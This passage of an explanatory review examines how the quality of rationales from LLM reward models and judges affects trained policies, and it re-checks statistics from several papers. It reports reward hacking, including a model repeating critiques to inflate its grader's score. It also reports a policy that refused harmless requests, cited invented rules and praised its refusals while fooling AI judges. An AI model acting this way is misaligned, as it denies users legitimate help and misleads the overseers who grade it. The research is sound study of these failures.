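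GPT-4o-mini scored 26.5% unaided, far worse than a coin toss, possibly because it approved nearly everything. If 36 of the 49 critiques were flawed, approving all 49 would give exactly that score. Rejecting all 49 would give 73.5%, which is what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored unaided. The paper doesn't say how many critiques were flawed, so it's hard to tell how much skill the middling scores reflect.

The comparison also favours matching because only the matching methods use the human critique. It therefore shows that a human critique is very useful to a grader, but not that counting matched points is the best way to use one. A fourth method, in which the model reads the human critique and then gives an overall judgment, would have separated the benefit of having the critique from the benefit of counting matched points. The hand labels may also favour matching if the people who assigned them had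 read the human critiques first.

### Paying extra for sound reasons

For training, Wang, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini with core points, partly because it was cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A critique passes if its F1 score is above 0.5. The reward is then −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and for a right verdict

reward = 1 + λ × pass

where pass is 1 or 0, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the reasons count.

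Suppose a model makes the four attempts at the library notices described earlier: one cites the hour, one cites A's brevity, one invents a misspelling, and one wrongly prefers B. Outcome-only training rewards the first three equally. With λ = 1, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. After normalisation within the group, the attempt that cites the hour gets +1.41, the two lucky ones get 0, and the wrong one gets −1.41. With λ = 0.5, the lucky attempts still get +0.23, against +1.15 for the sound one. When all the attempts reach the right verdict, an outcome-only reward provides no training signal, but the extra term still gives sound critiques a higher reward.

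The threshold can penalise thoroughness. When the human critique identifies a fatal error, the grading prompt counts only that error. A critique that points out the wrong hour and adds one other argument that the grader considers decisive has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it passes with an F1 of 0.67. With two such arguments, F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and the critique fails, even if everything in it is true.

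Wang, Wang and colleagues give a critique no credit for its reasons if its verdict is wrong, arguing that a wrong verdict rarely has a sound critique behind it. When they dropped this rule, the critique scores on HelpSteer3 stagnated or fell late in training.

In long training runs, the model also learned to exploit the grader by repeating the same critique many times, which raised the score for its reasons while its verdicts got worse. The team then told the grader to check for repetition first and give any repetitive critique a score of 0.

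### A learned grader for pairs without human critiques

Only 36,255 of the study's 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM is a copy of the reward model with a final layer that outputs one number. Its input is the request, both responses and the generated critique. The team trained it on the pairs with human critiques, which let them calculate the true reward.

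On the other pairs, a wrong verdict still earns 0. A right verdict earns either 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is higher, so a prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6 and a prediction of 0.7 gives 1. MetaRM can therefore add a bonus for good reasons but can't reduce the reward for a right verdict below 1.

The reward model's critiques change as it trains, so a grader trained only on its early critiques becomes less accurate. So at each step, the team updates MetaRM on the model's new critiques of pairs that humans have also critiqued, then uses it to grade critiques of the remaining pairs. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks in a smaller experiment, where the team hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3.

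| Reward for the half without human critiques | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| MetaRM trained once, then fixed | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| MetaRM updated throughout | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| MetaRM's prediction alone, verdict not checked | 55.8 | 61.4 |

Updating improved both models by less than a percentage point. In the first row, the model was rewarded for its reasons on only half of the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that this did even worse than rewarding only verdicts on all the data, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals. A developer with a few human critiques could therefore get a worse model by rewarding reasons only on the examples that have critiques.

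### Results

In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on all seven benchmarks with the full method than with the same training without a reward for reasons. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the full method and 61.6% without the reward, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores printed for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points. The correction also reduces the benefit of withholding credit when the verdict is wrong, from 2.0 points to 0.6.

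The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for an RM-R1 model of the same size and 74.6% for GPT-5. RM-R1 had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human critiques. Models that write reasons also don't always do better than those that don't. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs only a score, averaged 68.7%, well above the 7-billion-parameter model.

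According to the paper, the model gave right verdicts with flawed critiques much less often than other models of similar size. That measure resembles the training reward, so an improvement was likely. The model also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the validation set, compared with 1,633 after outcome-only training. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. But a wider vocabulary is weak evidence of better judgment, because the model may have learned the annotators' writing style.

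An editing experiment tested the content of the critiques more directly. The improved reward model selected two answers to each problem, and then either it or the outcome-only model criticised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critique to write a new answer and was told to change only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with the improved model's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-only model's. Both critics received the same answers and had the same editor, so the gap reflects the content of their critiques. But the gap is only eight of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the gains on mathematics and general requests were smaller.

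The team also used each reward model to train a chatbot for 100 steps. On Arena-Hard v2, the chatbot trained with the improved reward model won 52.3% of comparisons, lost 39.4% and tied the rest, averaged over four AI judges. Its answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain its advantage. That advantage varied by judge: it was 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro, but less than 6 with either Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. The chatbots received only scores, so better reasons could have helped them only by improving the reward model's verdicts.

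## What faulty rationales do to the models trained on them

A judge model's faulty rationales can harm the chatbot it trains only if its scores are also bad. A student model that imitates a teacher's rationales is more vulnerable to faulty rationales, because it learns to write the faulty text itself. Most experiments on this direct harm date from 2024. The evidence on chatbots trained by judges with faulty rationales is newer and harder to interpret.

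### Swapped and reversed rationales

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, corrupted rationales on purpose and measured the damage. Their method has no separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on labelled pairs by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They added a term that also trains the chatbot to explain the label:

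loss = DPO loss − γ log p(rationale | request, both answers, label)

The number γ sets how much weight the rationales get. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote rationales for up to 12,000 labelled pairs and was then trained on them. GPT-4o compared the resulting chatbots' answers.

In one test, the team shuffled the rationales among the pairs, so each one discussed a different request. The chatbot trained on these lost 99% of comparisons with the chatbot trained on the original rationales. In another test, the team rewrote the rationales to mean the opposite. The chatbot trained on those won 10% of comparisons with the original chatbot and lost 87%.

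Shuffled rationales, which were irrelevant to the request, did even more damage than reversed ones. One possible reason is that a reversed rationale still discusses the right request and may mention qualities that matter, such as clarity, even if it credits them to the wrong answer. A shuffled rationale teaches the chatbot to write text unrelated to its input, and the chatbot later uses the same parameters to answer users. The two tests aren't fully comparable, though, because the shuffled rationales were detailed and the reversed ones were general.

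Just and colleagues report no comparison between the chatbots trained on corrupted rationales and one trained on labels alone. But the chatbot trained on sound rationales beat ordinary DPO, which uses only labels, in just over 60% of comparisons. If shuffled rationales had merely been useless, the chatbot trained on them should have performed about as well as DPO and won far more than 1% of its comparisons with the sound-rationale chatbot, so bad rationales were probably much worse than none. However, every rationale in these tests was corrupted, and the mix of sound and faulty rationales that a real teacher produces could do much less damage.

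The chatbots also picked up qualities that the rationales praised. On one dataset, answers averaged 364 characters with rationales and 2,021 with DPO alone. The team noticed that answers became much shorter when rationales mentioned conciseness. General rationales, which named qualities such as clarity and directness, improved the chatbot faster than detailed ones. This may not hold for a reward model, which has to tell two clear and direct answers apart.

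The paper also derives a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training pairs and on new ones. The bound is tighter when the label can be inferred from the rationale and the rationale contains little else. A rationale consisting only of "A is better" fully meets both conditions. The theory can explain why irrelevant text slows learning, but not why a rationale should give evidence rather than restate the label.

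### Critiques from better and worse writers

Ye and colleagues studied naturally occurring faults by having six models of differing ability write critiques for 5,000 training pairs. Their reward models took critiques as input but were not trained to write them. At test time, each reward model received new critiques from the same model that had written its training critiques. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions for reward models built on three starting models. Precision is the share of a critique's content that an automatic grader judged factual, using GPT-4's critiques as the reference.

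| Critique writer | Precision (%) | 7B base model (%) | 35B base model (%) | 35B model already trained on preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5 | 71.8 | 90.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 63 | 43.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 69 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 71 | 66.8 | 71.9 | 84.3 |
| Command R | 71 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 87.9 |
| Command R+ | 77 | 69.9 | 81.4 | 72.8 |
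| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 75.0 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

Critiques from the weakest writer harmed the small model, and those from the strongest helped both base models most. But every writer's critiques lowered the accuracy of the model that had already learned to judge, and Command R+'s, which had the highest measured precision, lowered it most. The harm from a critique evidently depends on how well the model could judge without it. Precision doesn't fully explain the results even for the 7B model, which scored 8 points higher with Mixtral's critiques than with Command R's, although the two sets were equally precise.

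The six writers also differ in style and in what they notice, so the table can't show which fault caused the damage. Ye and colleagues didn't train any chatbots with these reward models, but assumed that a more accurate reward model produces a better chatbot.

### Students that imitate a teacher

No published study seems to have repeated the shuffling or reversal with a reward model that learns to write its own rationales. But recent results show that a student model can get worse even when its training rationales are good. Li and colleagues trained two models to imitate about 12,000 human critiques and their verdicts. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma3-12B. On RewardBench 2, the same kind of training lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 6 points and raised Gemma3-12B's by 9.

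If a model's performance drops after it is trained to imitate rationales, that is weak evidence that the rationales were faulty. The drop could also come from a mismatch that Mahan and colleagues suspected between the rationales a student is given and those it would write itself. A rise is just as hard to attribute. PARROT's ablation, for example, removed label anchoring and filtering together, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each.

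A direct test would start with rationales that people had checked against the outputs. Researchers would then edit 0%, 10% or 30% of them to cite flaws that the outputs don't have, leave every verdict unchanged, and train one student model on each version. Counting the false claims in the students' own rationales would show how much they had learned to invent flaws, and measuring their accuracy would show whether their verdicts had also changed for the worse. The same design would work for rationales that are vague or ignore the label.

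Bad critiques can also do harm outside training, when a chatbot uses them to revise an answer. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that all the chatbots tested improved their answers when given critiques from the paper's own model, but often made them worse when given critiques from a weaker judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B. This matters for systems like RationalRewards that use critiques to rewrite prompts.

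### How bad reasons can reach a policy

Suppose two reward models each pick the answer humans preferred in 75% of test pairs. One scores answers on empathy and sound advice. The other favors bulleted lists, which happen to appear in the preferred answer 75% of the time. A chatbot trained with the second model will soon put bullets in every answer, including the bad ones. Bullets then no longer indicate quality, and the chatbot's rewards rise whether or not its answers improve. The test could not reveal this problem because its answers were written before the chatbot adapted to the reward model.

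This is the argument for checking rationales even though the policy never sees them. If the second judge writes "A is better because it is easy to scan", the rationale reveals the problem. But the check is only as reliable as the link between the rationale and the verdict. A judge could cite empathy when bullet points actually determined its verdict, and grading its rationales would then give false reassurance.

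### The meta-judge in R-Align

*R-Align*, from February 2026, tests whether judges with worse reasons produce worse policies. Its meta-judge, Gemini 3 Pro, sees the request, both answers, a reference rationale and the rationale under review. It works in three stages:

1. It extracts the decisive factors from the reference rationale and ignores generic remarks.
2. It checks whether the other rationale explicitly names those factors.
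3. It accepts or rejects the rationale.

The main difference between the two library notices is that B gives the wrong hour. The meta-judge should accept the rationale "B sends readers an hour late", even if the rationale also praises A's brevity. It should reject "A is clearer" because it is vague, and "B misspells 'Monday'" because the misspelling is invented.

Besides spurious correctness, the paper reports a fidelity score, the share of all pairs for which a judge gives both the right verdict and an accepted rationale:

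fidelity = verdict accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B has a verdict accuracy of 74.1% and a spurious correctness of 40.0%, so its fidelity is 74.1% × 0.6, or 44.5%, as reported.

Most of the 14 existing models in the main comparison have similar verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, between 72% and 80%, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B have lower rates of spurious correctness when they reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher rate when it does so, 29.5% against 24.9%, which is an exception to the paper's claim that models do better with such reasoning.

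### Two judges with the same accuracy

The paper's main comparison is between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which differ in the quality of their reasons even though their verdicts are almost equally accurate on all three benchmarks.

| Measure (%) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| Verdict accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
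| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

The team used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The copy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer that another model had written for the same prompt, and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the reference also received −1, which limited how much the copy could gain by writing more.

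Rewards rose steadily with both judges. The policy's average on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but fell sharply with RRM-32B. The paper doesn't report the final average for the policy trained with RRM-32B, but its published correlations imply about 54.8, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B and 53.9 for the untrained policy. The policy trained with RRM-32B therefore seems to have lost most of its earlier gains.

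The two judges also differ in size and training, so their rationales are only one possible cause of the policy's failure. The paper doesn't describe the failing policy's answers either. The case that the rationales caused the failure would be much stronger if RRM-32B's rationales often praised bulleted lists and its policy's answers came to contain many of them.

### Training judges to give better reasons

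The team also trained two judges from each of two starting models, one with outcome-only training and one with R-Align. R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts the rationale, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than the reward used by Wang, Wang and colleagues, which still gives some credit for a right verdict with poor reasons. To reduce costs, the team used GPT-OSS-120B as the meta-judge during training. Its decisions agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's at an F1 of 84% to 91%.

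Each judge was then used to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The last column of the table gives the trained copy's average score on eight benchmarks, and the other columns give the judge's results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Fidelity (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training as a judge | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
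| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no training as a judge | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's verdicts slightly more accurate but raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align lowered it to 29.2% and also improved accuracy.

The paper's best-controlled comparison is between the two trained 8B judges, which share a starting model and labels. Their verdict accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 2.1 points higher on average. This is good evidence that verdict accuracy doesn't measure everything about a judge that affects the policy trained with it.

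The outcome-only judges fit the theory less well. In the 14B model, outcome-only training made the reasons much worse, but the resulting policy was slightly better than the one trained with the original judge. In the 8B model, it made the reasons on HelpSteer3 slightly better, but the policy was worse. These policy differences are half a point or less and may be noise. Still, a 7-point rise in spurious correctness did not visibly harm the policy.

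Much of the improvement also comes from benchmarks scored by AI judges. With the 14B judges, R-Align's policy scored a total of 18.7 points higher than the outcome-only policy across the eight benchmarks, and 12.8 of those points came from WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge, which test general conversation. Results were mixed on tests with checkable answers. Scores rose from 57.1 to 60.3 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and fell from 50.1 to 49.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9.

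Li and colleagues used their 12-billion-parameter judges to train a small chatbot and tested it on IFEval, where programs check whether an answer obeys its instructions. The chatbot scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% with the outcome-only judge and 87.1% with EnGRICH, which checks critiques against specific points. But EnGRICH's verdicts were also about 3 points more accurate, so better reasons may not have caused the gain. The chatbot scored 84.1% with the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, close to the outcome-only result. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a larger gain in creative writing, but its cause is also unclear because their reward for human-like reasons made verdicts more accurate too.

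### Testing the causal claim

*R-Align* says in its introduction that high spurious correctness directly causes policies to degenerate. The main statistical support for this claim is a correlation across seven judges, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, policy averages correlate at 0.947 with the judges' fidelity and only 0.366 with their verdict accuracy.

With only seven judges, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.53 to 0.88 for the second, so the two intervals overlap. Six of the judges are versions of just two models, so the group provides less evidence than seven unrelated judges would.

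The contrast also depends heavily on RRM-32B, which is fairly accurate but produced the worst policy. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without this model gives a different result.

| Benchmark | Fidelity, seven judges | Verdict accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B | Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.947 | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
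| RewardBench 2 | 0.924 | 0.382 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.963 | 0.220 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but verdict accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. There is no good reason to exclude RRM-32B, since fidelity should detect judges that look accurate but train bad policies, though we can't tell from one such judge how reliably it does so.

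Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference rationales, grades the judges against them, and gets the best fidelity score itself on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. Only the HelpSteer3 references draw on human comments. For RewardBench 2, PPE-Preference and most of the training data, Gemini 3 Pro was given the label and asked to justify it. If it found no material differences, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting support the label. These references can therefore have the same fault as any rationale written to fit a known label, and the paper describes no check that would remove such cases.

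The results on PPE-Preference suggest that this matters. Gemini 3 Pro picks the human choice in only 62.7% of pairs, about as often as Qwen3-8B, but only 1.6% of its correct verdicts count as spurious. If it had found the deciding reason in some pairs and guessed at random in the rest, 59% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. Human choices in this dataset may depend partly on taste, which would explain the low accuracy. In that case, the reference contains the reason a strong model would give for the label, which may not be the person's reason, and fidelity measures how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini 3 Pro's.

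That could still be a useful thing to measure, and the pattern also holds on HelpSteer3, where the references summarise what people wrote.

To test the meta-judge, Gemini 3 Pro, people graded 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3 against the same references it used. All 53 had reached the correct verdict. The meta-judge's decisions matched the human grades with an F1 of 0.90. If 60% of the rationales deserved acceptance, accepting all of them would have scored 0.75, so the meta-judge shows real skill. But the graders also took the references as given, so their grades don't test whether the references are right, and the sample includes no references written from a label alone.

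A verdict can have several valid reasons, so a rationale that differs from the reference may still justify it. The paper replies that strong models rarely fail the test, but this answers the objection only if those models agree because the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. They might also agree because they learned similar habits from similar data. A better test would be to have people read the rejected rationales without the reference and count those that justify the verdict.

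The R-Align judges learned from Gemini 3 Pro's rationales, while the outcome-only judges learned only from labels. Some of the policy gain may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge of which flaws matter. Researchers could test this by training a third judge to imitate the same rationales first, and then training it on verdicts alone. If a policy trained with that judge did as well as R-Align's, rewarding good reasons would not be necessary for the gain.

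### Reasoning copied from a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human judgment throughout. It scored answers from 0 to 9 to create training data for smaller judges, and later graded the policies trained with those judges. Some of the smaller judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then had reinforcement learning. Others had only reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how close their scores were to gpt-oss-120b's.

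The two kinds of judge, each with 4 billion parameters, agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But gpt-oss-120b gave high grades only to the policies trained by the judge that had imitated its reasoning. The other judge's policies earned rising rewards during training while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning, but used grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, had the highest agreement of the three, at 89.7, and its policies failed in the same way.

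This supports the main point of *R-Align*, that a judge's agreement on verdicts doesn't predict how a policy trained with it will behave. It also shows that using another model's reasoning as the standard is dangerous. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of one highly graded policy and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, cited invented rules and praised its own refusals. The judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b rewarded this behavior, as did gpt-oss-120b itself and GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard v2. On that benchmark, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing and ranked above Gemini 2.5, although it was based on the small Llama-3.1-8B.

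A judge can therefore learn a stronger model's reasoning well enough for a policy to discover the stronger model's weaknesses. Closely matching Gemini 3 Pro's rationales would not prevent this, nor would higher scores on benchmarks with AI judges. Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading prompt several times to describe the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.
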